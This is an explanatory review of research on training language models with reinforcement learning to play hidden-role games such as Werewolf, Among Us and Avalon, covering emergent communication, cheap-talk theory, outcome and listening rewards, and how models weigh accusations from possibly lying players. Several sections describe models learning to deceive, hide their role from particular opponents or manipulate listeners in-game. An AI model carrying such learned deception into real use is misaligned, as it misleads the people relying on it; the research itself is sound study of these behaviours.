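# How language models learn to discuss, accuse and deceive in social deduction games through reinforcement learning

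## Hidden roles, partial information and learning to communicate by reward

In a social deduction game, or hidden-role game, some players secretly belong to an opposing side and the others must find out who they are. The hidden side is small and usually knows everyone's role. The majority knows little beyond what its members have seen and what other players say, and some of those players are lying. Researchers have used such games for years to study how artificial agents cooperate and deceive, and more recently to train language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

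The best-known example is Werewolf, also called Mafia. Suppose seven people draw cards that make two of them werewolves and the other five villagers. At night everyone closes their eyes, then the two werewolves open theirs, recognise each other and silently pick a victim. In the morning the victim is out, and the six remaining players talk. One says her neighbour has been oddly quiet. The neighbour replies that this is how a werewolf would turn the group against someone. A third player, who is a werewolf, sides with whoever seems to be winning the argument. Then everybody votes, the player with the most votes leaves, and the next night begins. The villagers win if they vote out both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they are as numerous as the villagers.

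A village that voted at random would win this game one time in twelve. A single wrong vote loses the game, so the village would have to pick one of the two werewolves among six players (a 1/3 chance) and then, a night later, the last werewolf among four (a 1/4 chance). To do better, the players have to use what they can infer from each other's talk and votes.

The benefit of discussion can depend on whether players speak simultaneously or in turn. In *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had groups of 8 to 100 copies of one language model play Mafia and compared their votes with the exact odds of blind voting. The agents adapted by rewriting private strategy notes between games, without reinforcement learning. With 46 players, five of them mafia, the majority won 70% of games when everyone wrote a statement at the same time, and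 29% when nobody could make statements. Speaking in turn removed most of this advantage across the group sizes tested. Players who heard earlier speakers before committing themselves still produced landslide votes, but those votes hit mafia members little more often than chance.

Three other games come up often in this research. *Among Us* takes place on a map, where crewmates walk between rooms doing small tasks while an imposter, who knows every role, tries to kill them unseen. When someone finds a body, the survivors discuss and vote, and a crewmate can check what others claim against what she saw. In *Avalon*, players vote on whom to send on a series of missions, and a secret opponent who gets onto the team can sabotage the mission. One loyal player, Merlin, knows the opponents from the start but must only hint at who they are, because the opponents can still win by identifying him at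 the end. *One Night Werewolf* has only one night, one discussion and one vote. Players with certain roles look at or swap cards during the night, so a player may have changed sides without knowing it.

### Acting on part of the picture

All these games are partially observable, so no ordinary player sees the full state of the game. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard formulation in which player *i* receives an observation *o* and takes an action *a* at each step, and knows only its own history, τ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ). One crewmate may have seen Green walk away from a body, while another saw only an empty corridor. Discussion can add the first crewmate's information to the second's history.

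A policy π(a | τ) assigns a probability to each possible action a, given the history τ. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The aim is to maximise the expected sum of future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The agent doesn't need examples of good moves, but someone has to decide what earns a reward, and in a game the obvious choice is winning.

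A language model needs little alteration to fit this scheme. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Sarkar and colleagues write a player's whole history as text and let the model continue it. If the legal moves are to wait, to go east or to report a body, the program samples from only those three continuations, according to their probabilities. A vote works the same way, with the players' names as the options. To speak, the model produces tokens until it has a sentence. Because one network moves, talks and votes, training that changes one of these behaviors can change the others.

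Two training algorithms are common. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes actions more likely when they earned more reward than expected and less likely when they earned less, while keeping each new version of the policy close to the previous one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model attempt the same situation several times and scores each attempt by how far its reward is above or below the group's average.

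### Inventing a code for a shared reward

Well before anyone trained language models this way, researchers asked whether agents with no language could develop one if their reward depended on it. This field is called emergent communication, and its standard experiment is the referential game, which is based on the philosopher David Lewis's signalling games.

*Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) studies a very simple case of learning to communicate by reward. Two neural networks, a sender and a receiver, are shown the same two photographs, but only the sender is told which one is the target. The sender picks one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100 initially meaningless symbols, and the receiver, which gets the photographs in random order, uses that symbol to choose one. Both networks get a reward of 1 if the receiver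 chooses the target and 0 otherwise, with no other supervision. After 50,000 training games, the pairs succeeded in 99 to 100% of test games.

The photographs showed 463 kinds of object, but one type of sender used only two symbols, which seemed to divide the world roughly into living and non-living things. That distinction is enough to tell most random pairs apart, which was all the agents were rewarded for. To make the symbols more like human words, Lazaridou and colleagues alternated the game with a second task in which the sender learned the ordinary names of objects. People who then saw the sender's word and the two pictures chose the right picture 68% of the time, sometimes by association, as when the sender used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea.

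In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, Havrylov and Titov (2017) let the sender write strings of up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000, and made the receiver find the target among 127 other images. The resulting code had some structure. In a sample they inspected, symbol 5747 in first position went with pictures of animals, while the same symbol in third position matched no category they could recognise. Reinforcement learning was the weaker method, usually needing about five times as many updates as a technique that passes an approximate error signal back through the message, from receiver to sender. But that technique treats the two agents almost as one system, which is awkward for separate players, especially opponents.

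Learning to communicate from reward alone is hard because a message is useless until someone understands it, and there is nothing to understand until messages carry information. For example, a crewmate might think, from what she has seen, that Red is the imposter with probability 0.6 and Blue with probability 0.4. Another player has just begun to develop a signal for "Blue", and sends it 52% of the time when Blue is guilty and 48% of the time when Red is. Hearing it should raise her suspicion of Blue from 40% to about 42%, so she still votes for Red. The speaker therefore gets no reward for having made the signal slightly informative, and has no reason to make it more so. With these numbers, the signal would need to be right more than 60% of the time to change her vote.

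Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a general trap in which the speaker sends random symbols, the listener ignores them, and neither can gain by changing alone. They often saw agents fall into it. The usual practice of rewarding some randomness to keep agents exploring makes the problem worse because it pushes the speaker back towards random symbols.

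Eccles and colleagues add separate training terms for the speaker and the listener. The speaker's term is based on mutual information, I(m; x) = H(m) − H(m | x), where H(m) measures how varied its messages are overall and H(m | x) measures how unpredictable they remain once one knows what the speaker has experienced. The difference is large when the speaker uses its whole vocabulary but chooses consistently in any given situation. The listener's term compares its action probabilities with and without the incoming messages, and rewards a difference between the two. Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that most ways of satisfying these terms are useless for the task, and that many ways of reacting to messages are harmful. The terms only get the agents to use the channel, so that the ordinary reward can then shape how they use it.

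A test for communication has to check both what messages reveal and whether they have any effect. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) found agents whose messages revealed what they were about to do but had no effect on any other agent or on the environment. Someone looking only at the messages would have concluded that the agents were communicating.

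### Cheap talk between opponents

Some speakers in a hidden-role game want the listener to be wrong, whereas the sender and receiver in a referential game want the same thing. Economists have a well-developed theory of communication between people whose interests conflict in this way. In cheap talk, a speaker can say anything without penalty and the listener cannot verify it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie.

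The classic analysis is *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). An informed sender makes a statement, and a receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel showed that when the two want somewhat different actions, the sender in equilibrium reports only which part of a range its information lies in.

For example, suppose the sender knows a number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to guess it exactly, and the sender wants the guess to be 0.1 too high. Precise reports cannot last, because the sender would exaggerate and the receiver would learn to discount them. Two vague messages can still work. If "low" means below 0.3 and "high" means above it, the receiver guesses 0.15 or 0.65. A sender whose number is exactly 0.3 would like a guess of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the messages.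 Senders with lower numbers prefer "low" and those with higher numbers prefer "high", so none of them has a reason to lie. If the sender instead wants the guess to be too high by 0.25 or more, the only equilibrium left is what theorists call babbling, in which messages carry no information. When one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, no equilibrium is worth more to either player than babbling, according to a lecture on cheap talk from MIT OpenCourseWare.

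*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021), by Noukhovitch and colleagues, tested whether agents that learn by reward communicate when their interests partly conflict. It used a modified sender-receiver game that covers a range of such conflicts. Earlier work had reported only negative results for competing agents trained with standard reinforcement learning. In this game, agents trained with standard algorithms did learn to communicate under partial conflict, and the amount of communication was proportional to how cooperative the game was. The paper also separates communication from manipulation, in which one agent's messages lead the other to act against its own interests. This distinction is important when some players are imposters.

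Discussion in Werewolf still serves a purpose despite the zero-sum result, because a listener does not know whether the speaker is a teammate or an opponent. In a game with five players and one imposter, three of the four other players share a crewmate's goal. It therefore makes sense for her to give what they say some trust, and an imposter survives by exploiting that trust. Sarkar and colleagues call statements in Mafia unfalsifiable, but Among Us is not pure cheap talk, because other players can sometimes check a claim. An imposter who claims to have been in the east room may be talking to someone who was there.

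In *RLupus*, an early attempt to let agents learn to communicate in a social deduction game, Brandizzi, Grossi and Iocchi (2021) trained villagers in Werewolf with PPO. Players had no words and could only send a short string of numbers with each vote. In nine-player games, the villagers won 4.4% of the time without a signal, 19% with a single bit and 45% with nine bits. More capacity did not always help, as they won only 19% of the time with nine symbols that could each take nine values. With 21 players, the villagers won 42% of the time without a signal, 25% with a single bit and 98% with nine bits. Brandizzi and colleagues suspect that training with the single bit got stuck in a poor solution.

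These effects are large, but the opposition was weak. The werewolves followed hand-written rules, and in these comparisons they voted against villagers at random. Because they didn't learn, they never discovered how to exploit the villagers' signals. Brandizzi and colleagues left the question of what the signals meant to future work.

### Two senses of "emergent"

Emergent communication originally meant that agents developed a new code, as the villagers in *RLupus* and the senders in referential games did. The term now also covers new uses of an existing language. Sarkar and colleagues start with a model that already knows English and describe its communication as emergent when, after training, it accuses suspects and offers evidence. The experiments that train language models on social deduction games concern this second sense.

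Havrylov and Titov trained their sender to produce strings that statistically resembled English captions, but pointed out that the words might not keep their English meanings. "Red", for example, could still end up referring to blue. The training also reduced the sender's success rate from 96% to 53%, about what a receiver achieved with real human captions. A private code can earn more reward than English-like messages, and a language model trained under the same pressure may drift towards one.

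Still, starting from English removes much of the two-sided problem. A crewmate built on a language model can interpret "I saw Red next to the body" in its first game, so an informative sentence has at least a chance of helping. But the crewmate may draw the wrong conclusion. Before any training on the game, the model that Sarkar and colleagues used frequently voted out the wrong player.

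## What winning and losing alone can teach

The simplest remedy for a model that votes out the wrong players is to let it play many games and reward it for winning. Sarkar and colleagues used this as the baseline for their method. Their crewmates played a text-only version of *Among Us*.

### A game made of text

The map is a small grid of rooms. Training games used three layouts (1 × 3, 2 × 2 and 2 × 3) and always had four crewmates and one imposter. Each crewmate had three to five tasks in various rooms. Walking to the next room takes time, but moving within a room does not.

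To do a task, a crewmate stays in the right room for a fixed period and receives no observations during that time, so it could miss a murder in the same room. A crewmate doing a task looks the same to others as a player who is just waiting, so the imposter, who has no tasks, can pretend to do one by standing still. The imposter can kill a crewmate in the same room, but must then wait for a cooldown before killing again. The body stays where it fell until somebody finds and reports it.

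One crewmate's observation at step 56 begins "You are in room (0, 1). You see Player Green leaving to room 2." It then names an unfinished task in the room. The crewmate can go north, go south, wait or do the task, and each option has its own token. In this example it waits. If someone later finds a body in room (0, 1), the line about Green becomes evidence, but nothing at step 56 marks it as important.

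A report brings all the players to a central room, where the program announces who died and who found the body. The living players then speak in random order, two turns each. A message can be up to 20 tokens long, roughly the length of the longest ready-made messages in the original game's "quick chat". After that, everyone votes for a living player or abstains. The player with the most votes leaves the game, but nobody leaves if there is a tie or abstaining gets the most votes.

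The crewmates receive a reward of +1 if they vote out the imposter or finish all their tasks. They receive −1 if the imposter is no longer outnumbered, which in these games means only one crewmate is left. Sarkar and colleagues also gave rewards for completing tasks, but none for a correct vote or a helpful message.

A single player's history in this game often reaches tens of thousands of tokens. Most language models are transformers, which look back over all earlier tokens whenever they process a new one, so each step takes more computation as the game goes on. Sarkar and colleagues used RWKV, a recurrent model, which keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it with each token. The ten-thousandth token therefore needs no more time or memory than the tenth. In training, the program can carry the summary through a history of any length while computing corrections over only a limited stretch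 at a time. The drawback is that the model can use an event such as Green's departure at step 56 in the discussion only if the summary still holds it. Most of the experiments used a version with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to train on one graphics processor within two days.

### Which vote earned the win?

Suppose Pink, Yellow and Blue are the surviving crewmates, and Green is the imposter. Pink saw Green walk away from the body and votes for Green. Blue and Green vote for Yellow, and Yellow votes for Blue. Yellow is voted out, Green soon kills Pink, and the crewmates lose, so Pink gets a reward of −1 even though it voted correctly.

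In another game that reaches the same position, Pink votes for Blue, who is innocent. But Yellow and Blue both vote for Green, while Green votes for Yellow. Green leaves, and the crewmates win, so Pink gets +1 despite its wrong vote. A training algorithm that had only these two games would make Pink's wrong vote more likely and its correct vote less likely.

The algorithm has to work out which of many actions, by several players, led to the result. This is called the credit assignment problem. Reinforcement learning deals with it by averaging over many games, and for votes the average is fairly informative. If the other three players each vote at random for someone other than themselves, a correct vote for Green by Pink gets Green out 41% of the time, while a vote for anyone else gets Green out 7% of the time.

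Messages are harder to learn from, because a message only matters if it changes somebody else's vote. Suppose Pink votes for Green and also says something that raises Yellow's chance of voting for Green from 1/3 to 1/2. Green's chance of leaving rises from 41% to 50%. Even if this vote settled the game, it would take more than 200 games with the message, and as many without it, to tell the two rates apart with any confidence. Sarkar and colleagues collected games in batches of 30. The players also rarely repeat a sentence exactly, so the algorithm has to learn from many different messages that had similar effects.

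In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) start from existing game records and then train on Werewolf outcomes. They point out that spreading one final reward over every token makes the training signal noisier as the number of turns grows.

In Sarkar and colleagues' experiment, training on the outcome raised the crewmates' win rate well above that of an untrained model more than four times as large. But the crewmates still struggled to identify the imposter. Starting from a model that could already do this did not help, because it quickly lost the ability and ended up voting for every player with equal probability.

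The higher win rate probably came from completing tasks. Crewmates can win without identifying the imposter if they finish their tasks in time, and they received extra rewards for finishing them. A model could therefore win more games by moving around the map more efficiently, even if it voted at random.

A noisy reward explains why a model might fail to learn to vote well, but it explains less clearly why a model would lose that skill, since good votes should still earn somewhat more than bad ones. One possible cause is the penalty for departing from the base model's probabilities, which Sarkar and colleagues included to keep the talk in English. As they define it, the penalty covers every action, including votes. The base model often voted for the wrong player, so the penalty may have pulled a model that had learned to vote better back towards the base model's choices. Sarkar and colleagues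 did not test this explanation.

### The same reward in six games

Some features of *Among Us*, such as its tasks, could make outcomes unusually uninformative. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tried outcome rewards in six games with quite different rules. In each game they trained the model that controlled one player, while language models that did not learn controlled the others. The trained player was loyal in some games and a hidden opponent in others. It received a reward of 1 if its side achieved its objective and 0 otherwise.

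Three of the games were Werewolf, One Night Werewolf and Avalon. In the fourth, Secret Hitler, players elect a government each round, which passes policies that favour one side or the other. In Spyfall, everyone except a spy knows a secret location, and the players question one another to identify the spy. In Deception: Murder in Hong Kong, investigators look for a murderer among themselves, using clues from a player who knows the answer but may not state it.

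The table gives the average reward at different points in training. Dashes mark values that Zhang and colleagues do not state as numbers.

| Game | Start | Average over training | Peak | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret Hitler | – | 0.61 | – | 0.63 |
| Avalon | 0.23 | 0.25 | – | 0.39 |
| Werewolf | – | – | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| One Night Werewolf | – | 0.52 | – | close to start |
| Spyfall | – | 0.40 | – | 0.50 |
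| Deception | – | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Zhang and colleagues consider Secret Hitler the clearest success. They suggest that its elections and policies give relatively clear evidence of which side each player is on. However, the average reward is nearly as high as the final reward, so it must have been high for much of the training. The model may have learned quickly or won often from the start. In Avalon, the average reward is barely above the starting value, so any learning came late.

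The peaks are weak evidence of learning. In Werewolf the reward peaked at 0.88 and ended at 0.38. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the model finding useful ways to accuse and vote but not learning to use them reliably. Chance could produce much of this pattern. The peaks and final values for four of the games (0.38, 0.50, 0.63, 0.75 and 0.88) are all close to multiples of one eighth, as they would be if each point were an average of eight games. In that case, a model that always had an even chance of winning would win at least seven of the eight games at about one point in 28. The final values in Werewolf, Spyfall and Deception would be just as uncertain.

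Still, none of this suggests steady improvement in Werewolf, One Night Werewolf, Spyfall or Deception. Zhang and colleagues blame the problem that Pink's votes illustrate. A player can do something useful in a game it loses, and very different play can lead to the same result. They conclude that outcomes are often more useful for testing a trained model than as the only reward in training.

### The Assassin's guess

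In the five-player version of Avalon that *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (2019) describes, three players are loyal and two are spies. If the loyal side wins three missions, one spy, the Assassin, gets one guess at which loyal player is Merlin.

According to *Training an Assassin AI for The Resistance* (2022), human Assassins in five-player online games guessed correctly 44.8% of the time. A random guess is right one time in three.

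Zhang and colleagues repeated their Avalon experiment with the trained player always in the same role: the Assassin, Merlin, an ordinary loyal player or an ordinary spy. As before, the player was rewarded only for winning. The Assassin was never told during training who Merlin was or whether its suspicions during the game were right. Only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily, while results for the other three roles were much noisier.

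The Assassin's replies also became shorter as its reward went up. Zhang and colleagues read some of the games and found that it often agreed briefly during missions and votes, then concentrated on its final guess. Its remarks before the guess apparently did little to help it win. The model therefore learned to take less part in the discussion in the role where outcome training worked best.

The Assassin's final guess avoids most of the credit problem because no other player's action comes between the guess and the reward. Once the game gets that far, the Assassin wins if it names Merlin and loses if it doesn't. By comparison, Pink's correct vote removed the imposter only 41% of the time when the others voted at random. Merlin's hints affect the reward much less directly, because their result depends on how all the other players interpret them.

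The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The experiment tracked wins and reply length, neither of which shows how often the Assassin identified Merlin. Spies can also win by sabotaging missions, so some of the improvement could have come from sabotage. And since the other players were fixed models, the Assassin may have learned to spot Merlin from one particular model's habits, which might not help against a person.

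Even so, the Assassin's success and the crewmates' random voting fit a simple rule. Rewarding the outcome works well when the outcome depends mainly on one identifiable decision by the player in training, and badly when it depends on a whole conversation and several other players' votes.

### Replaying the same deal

That rule is too strict. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on Werewolf and two other hidden-role games with win-or-loss rewards, and it learned to coordinate votes with its teammates. They cite Zhang and colleagues' negative result and ask what such rewards do teach.

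Their training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate the turns stronger models took in 292 games they won. This raised its win rate against Gemma-3-27B, a much larger model, from 33% to 57%. The second stage rewarded the model for winning, which raised its win rate to 81%. The share of the majority's votes that went to a hidden player rose from 41% to 63% after the first stage and to 82% after the second.

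In the second stage, the model controlled one player, whose teammates were frozen copies of the model from the first stage. Each update used 36 deals. Each deal fixed the roles, seats and random seed, and the program played it eight times. The algorithm, GRPO, compared only games from the same deal. If the trained player's side wins three of the eight games, each of that player's turns scores about +1.3 in the wins and about −0.8 in the losses. If the side wins or loses all eight, the deal has no effect on the scores.

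This does not identify which turn decided the game, and a pointless remark in a won game still gets +1.3. But it removes much of the luck. A player with an easy deal no longer gets credit for winning it, because the other seven attempts had the same advantage. The training also used many games, with 288 for each update and about 52,000 over the 180 updates of the main run.

The improvement was clearest in how the villagers worked together in Werewolf. After the imitation stage, all the villagers voted for the same werewolf on the first day in 15 of 60 games, and they won nine of those. After outcome training, they did so in 37 of 60 games and won 36. The Seer, a villager who can check one player's role each night, also shared what it had found in 63% of cases, up from 35%. Training did not directly reward voting together or sharing this information.

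Sarkar et al. had also tried outcome training on a model that could already find the hidden player, but their model lost that ability. The two experiments differ in many ways, including the games and the size of the models, but one difference fits the earlier suspicion about the penalty. He et al. penalised departures from the model that had finished the imitation stage, which already voted fairly well, while Sarkar et al. penalised departures from the original base model, which did not. He et al. did not report outcome training without the imitation stage, so it is unclear how much of their success depended on that stage.

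Learning beside frozen teammates also seems to have helped. Compared with the model that controlled one player, a model that controlled its whole team during training did about as well on the three training games (80%), but won less often on three new games (about 47%, compared with 54%). When the model controlled both teams, training collapsed after about 90 updates, and the model produced text until it hit the length limit.

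The gains also depended on which side the model played. Against Qwen3.8-27B, a model it had never met in training, its win rate on the majority side rose from 41% to 57% over the outcome stage. Its win rate on the hidden side stayed at 37.5% against Qwen, although it rose from 52% to 74% against Gemma. The model had apparently learned to hide from Gemma in particular. Finding a hidden player relies more on the claims and votes that any opponent makes, which may be why that skill transferred to Qwen.

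The model also learned to copy other players' speeches more often, which was less useful than coordination. Near-copies rose from 19% of its speeches to 52% after 120 updates, then fell to 24% by update 240. Echoing a teammate can help a group agree on a vote, so copying may have earned some reward, but occasionally a player repeated a sentence that accused it by name.

Longer training also made the model worse at unfamiliar games. Between updates 180 and 240, its win rate rose from 81% to 86% on the games it was practising and fell from 54% to 45% on the others. In *Chameleon*, one of the unfamiliar games, a hidden player who gets caught can still win by guessing a secret word. The model guessed the word correctly 92% of the time at update 180, but only 37% of the time at update 240. In some of the later games, it said that it needed to eat some cheese, then gave its own clue as its guess.

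## Training listening: predicting the hidden role from the discussion

The program that runs a social deduction game stores every player's role from the start. Training on outcomes uses these roles only to decide who won. Sarkar and colleagues also use them during the discussion to grade each crewmate's guesses about the imposter.

### A question before and after each message

Suppose Pink, Yellow, Blue and the imposter, Green, meet after a murder. Before anyone speaks, and again after every message, the program queries each crewmate about whom it would vote for at that moment. These belief queries don't affect the game.

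At each query, the model has its whole history up to that moment: the rooms it walked through, the players it saw there and everything anyone has said so far. It doesn't write an answer. The program reads off the probability of each possible vote, so Pink's belief might be 0.6 for Green, 0.3 for Blue and 0.1 for Yellow. The listening loss then depends only on the probability of the correct vote:

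L = −log π(q | τ)

Here τ is Pink's history, q is a vote for the true imposter, and π(q | τ) is the probability Pink's model gives to that vote. If Pink suspects the three other players equally, Green gets a probability of 1/3 and the loss is 1.10. At 0.6 the loss is 0.51, and at 0.95 it is 0.05. If Pink is nearly sure that someone else is the imposter and gives Green 0.05, the loss is 3.00.

Training adjusts the network to lower this number, which raises the probability of Green's name and lowers the others. The adjustment for Green's name is proportional to 1 − π(q | τ), so a model already nearly certain of the right answer hardly changes.

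The loss also penalizes overconfidence. Suppose Pink's evidence leaves only Green and Blue as suspects, and Green is guilty in 60% of games with this kind of evidence. If the model gives Green a probability of 0.6, its average loss is 0.67. If it gives Green 0.95, its average loss rises to 1.23, because the loss is 3.00 in every game where Blue is guilty. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each suspect is guilty given that kind of evidence.

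The correct answer comes from the game's own records, so nobody has to label the games or show the model how a good player reasons. The answer is used only to calculate the loss, and the crewmate never sees it during play. The games can come from any players, including ones much worse than the model being trained. However, somebody has to specify a question that is worth answering and that the environment can grade. Sarkar and colleagues describe this dependence on the task as a key limitation.

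This gives the model much more to learn from than the final result does. If four survivors speak twice each, their eight messages lead to nine queries. With three crewmates answering each query, one meeting produces 27 marked guesses. The marks also don't depend on what other players do, so a correct guess gets a good mark even if the crewmates lose. Because the model's belief is also its voting probability, improving its guesses improves its votes.

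The first query comes before anyone has spoken, so it trains the model to interpret what it saw. A crewmate who watched Green kill somebody should assign nearly all the probability of being the impostor to Green. Later queries also train the model to interpret the discussion. If a lie by Green lowers the probability Pink assigns to Green from 0.5 to 0.3, Pink's loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20, and the model gets a larger correction at the point where it believed the lie.

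### Learning from random play

To see what listening alone can achieve, Sarkar and colleagues trained a policy only to listen, with no reward for winning. In its training games, all the players moved at random and the untrained base model wrote their messages.

These games are badly played, but they contain murders, bodies and players leaving rooms, along with a record of who was guilty. A model can learn from them that a player seen leaving a room is a suspect if a body is found there. It cannot learn which moves help a player win, because the loss does not distinguish useful moves from useless ones. It also does not learn to talk about what it saw.

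The listener probably also learns little about interpreting good testimony. The base model's messages were mostly unfocused. It invented a wider story around the game and played a crewmate in it. If players rarely report real evidence, the listener gets little practice at using such reports.

Even so, the loss had a large effect. Sarkar and colleagues applied it to five sizes of the same base model, RWKV, using the same amount of random play for each. The table shows how accurately the models identified the imposter before and after training, along with their perplexity on LAMBADA, a standard test of predicting the last word of a passage. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

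| Parameters | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | LAMBADA perplexity before | LAMBADA perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 169 million | 0.15 | 0.60 | 27.5 | 45.1 |
| 430 million | 0.18 | 0.61 | 11.2 | 19.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.20 | 0.62 | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| 3 billion | 0.14 | 0.64 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| 7 billion | 0.22 | 0.65 | 4.1 | 5.2 |

Before training, all five models did worse than a player who picks one of three suspects at random. They did about as well as a player who picks at random from the whole ballot, which has five options when four players survive, including abstaining and presumably voting for oneself. After training, the smallest model was almost three times as accurate as the largest model had been before training. Size added little, since a model with about forty times as many parameters was only five percentage points more accurate.

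One possible reason is that some crewmates see nothing useful, and no amount of reasoning will tell them which of three players is guilty. If 43% of the guesses came from crewmates with conclusive evidence and the rest were blind choices among three suspects, even a perfect reasoner would score 0.62. Sarkar and colleagues don't break the accuracy down by what each crewmate had seen, so this explanation is only a guess.

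Random play also means that the imposter doesn't avoid killing in front of witnesses, so crewmates get evidence that a sensible imposter would deny them. Accuracy may therefore be lower in harder games than the table suggests.

All five models became worse at predicting ordinary text, and the perplexity of the two smallest rose by well over 50%. This may be partly because the formula for listening-only training has no penalty for departing from the base model. A model can get better at naming the imposter while losing some of the language ability it will later need for the discussion.

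### Reading real discussions for a reward

Zhang and colleagues trained a similar skill, which they call social reading, on transcripts of games that language models actually played. The model sees part of a game and names the side each player is on in Avalon, or the werewolves in Werewolf. A program computes the reward by comparing the model's answer with the true roles.

The listening loss can raise the probability of the right name even if the model would almost never have chosen it, whereas a reward based on the true roles can only favour answers that the model produces. With GRPO, which Zhang and colleagues used, the model learns nothing about the hidden roles from a group of equally wrong answers.

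When the model names a set of werewolves, its score is F1, which combines the share of named players who are werewolves with the share of werewolves who were named. The model therefore gets credit for partial knowledge, which it would not get from a win or loss alone. If the werewolves are Red and Blue, naming Red and Green scores 0.5, because half the names are right and half the werewolves are missing. Naming only Red scores 0.67, and naming Red, Blue and Green scores 0.8.

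The next table gives approximate accuracy early and late in training.

| Model | Avalon, early | Avalon, late | Werewolf, early | Werewolf, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-7B | – | – | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The Avalon entry for DeepSeek-7B is missing because the preprint calls that curve a placeholder for an unfinished run. In earlier runs, the reward led DeepSeek to trade off accuracy on loyal players against finding the spies.

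That trade-off matters for all the Avalon figures. In a five-player game with two spies, a model that called everyone loyal would label 60% of the players correctly without identifying a single spy. Most of the starting values are close to 60%, so the smaller Avalon gains are hard to interpret. The Werewolf score is harder to inflate this way, because a model has to name werewolves to get any credit.

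Zhang and colleagues also followed one Qwen2.5-7B run in more detail to see whether the model used new evidence as it came in. In Werewolf, training raised its F1 score from about 0.42 to 0.53 on the first day, from 0.38 to 0.68 on the second and from 0.34 to 0.75 on the third. The model had done slightly worse with more of the game to read before training, but did much better with it afterwards. The same reversal appeared in Avalon, where training raised accuracy from about 0.58 to 0.71 after the first mission and from 0.41 to 0.80 after the third.

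The differences in gains between days fit Zhang and colleagues' view that the model learned to combine claims, votes and deaths over time. If training had only taught the model to format its answers correctly, the gains would probably be similar on every day. However, the result comes from one run, and the games that reach a third day are not a random sample, since some games end earlier.

In Werewolf, the reward rose in each of four runs with different random seeds, by 20.2, 17.4, 35.7 and 14.8 percentage points between the first 20 and last 20 updates. The answers did not become systematically longer. Training with rewards for winning had not produced such steady improvement in Werewolf. In Avalon, it worked most clearly for the Assassin, whose final guess is close to a reading task.

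Like the Assassin, these models may have partly learned the habits of the language models whose discussions they read. The gains across five models show that many models can learn the task, but not that any could predict a human player's hidden role.

### When the accuser may be lying

An accusation is one player's claim about another, and the accuser may be an opponent. A good listener has to judge the claim and the accuser together. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how models without special training do this.

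Seven open-weight language models played 200 games of Werewolf, each with two werewolves among seven players. Claude Opus 4.6 then picked out 1,224 messages in which one player voiced suspicion of another or accused them outright. Two of the researchers labelled 150 of these messages, and Claude agreed with them on 144.

For each message, the model took the position of one or two surviving players on the village side. It read the game up to the message and rated both the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a werewolf). It then saw the message and its own earlier ratings, and rated how much its opinion of each player had changed on another scale from −3 to +3. The test covered 40 configurations of open-weight models with 1 to 120 billion parameters, including some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

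Before the message, the models could partly distinguish werewolves from villagers. The smallest models rated true werewolves 0.80 points closer to "werewolf" than true villagers, and models above 10 billion parameters rated them about 1.3 points closer. But a direct accusation then moved the rating of the accused towards "werewolf" by 0.98 points if the accuser was a villager, and still by 0.74 points if the accuser was a werewolf. In both cases, the models also rated the accuser as more innocent than before.

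The effect depended heavily on whether the model already trusted the accuser. The table shows the average change in suspicion of the accused. Trust means the model had earlier rated the accuser −3 or −2, and distrust means it had rated the accuser +2 or +3.

| Models | Trusted villager | Trusted werewolf | Distrusted villager | Distrusted werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
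| 5–9 billion | 1.04 | 1.18 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 10–29 billion | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 30 billion and above | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.10 | −0.12 |
| Six closed models | 0.63 | 0.81 | −0.46 | −0.62 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that open-weight models with up to 120 billion parameters cannot reliably combine what a message says with how trustworthy its source is. They stress that trusted werewolves are as persuasive as trusted villagers.

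That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a listener who trusts two accusers equally has no reason to treat them differently when one is a werewolf. The mistake was trusting the werewolf. The listener could still check the accusation against the rest of the game, but the models did this poorly. Suspicion of the accused rose by 0.97 when a trusted werewolf made a false accusation and by 0.89 when the accusation was true.

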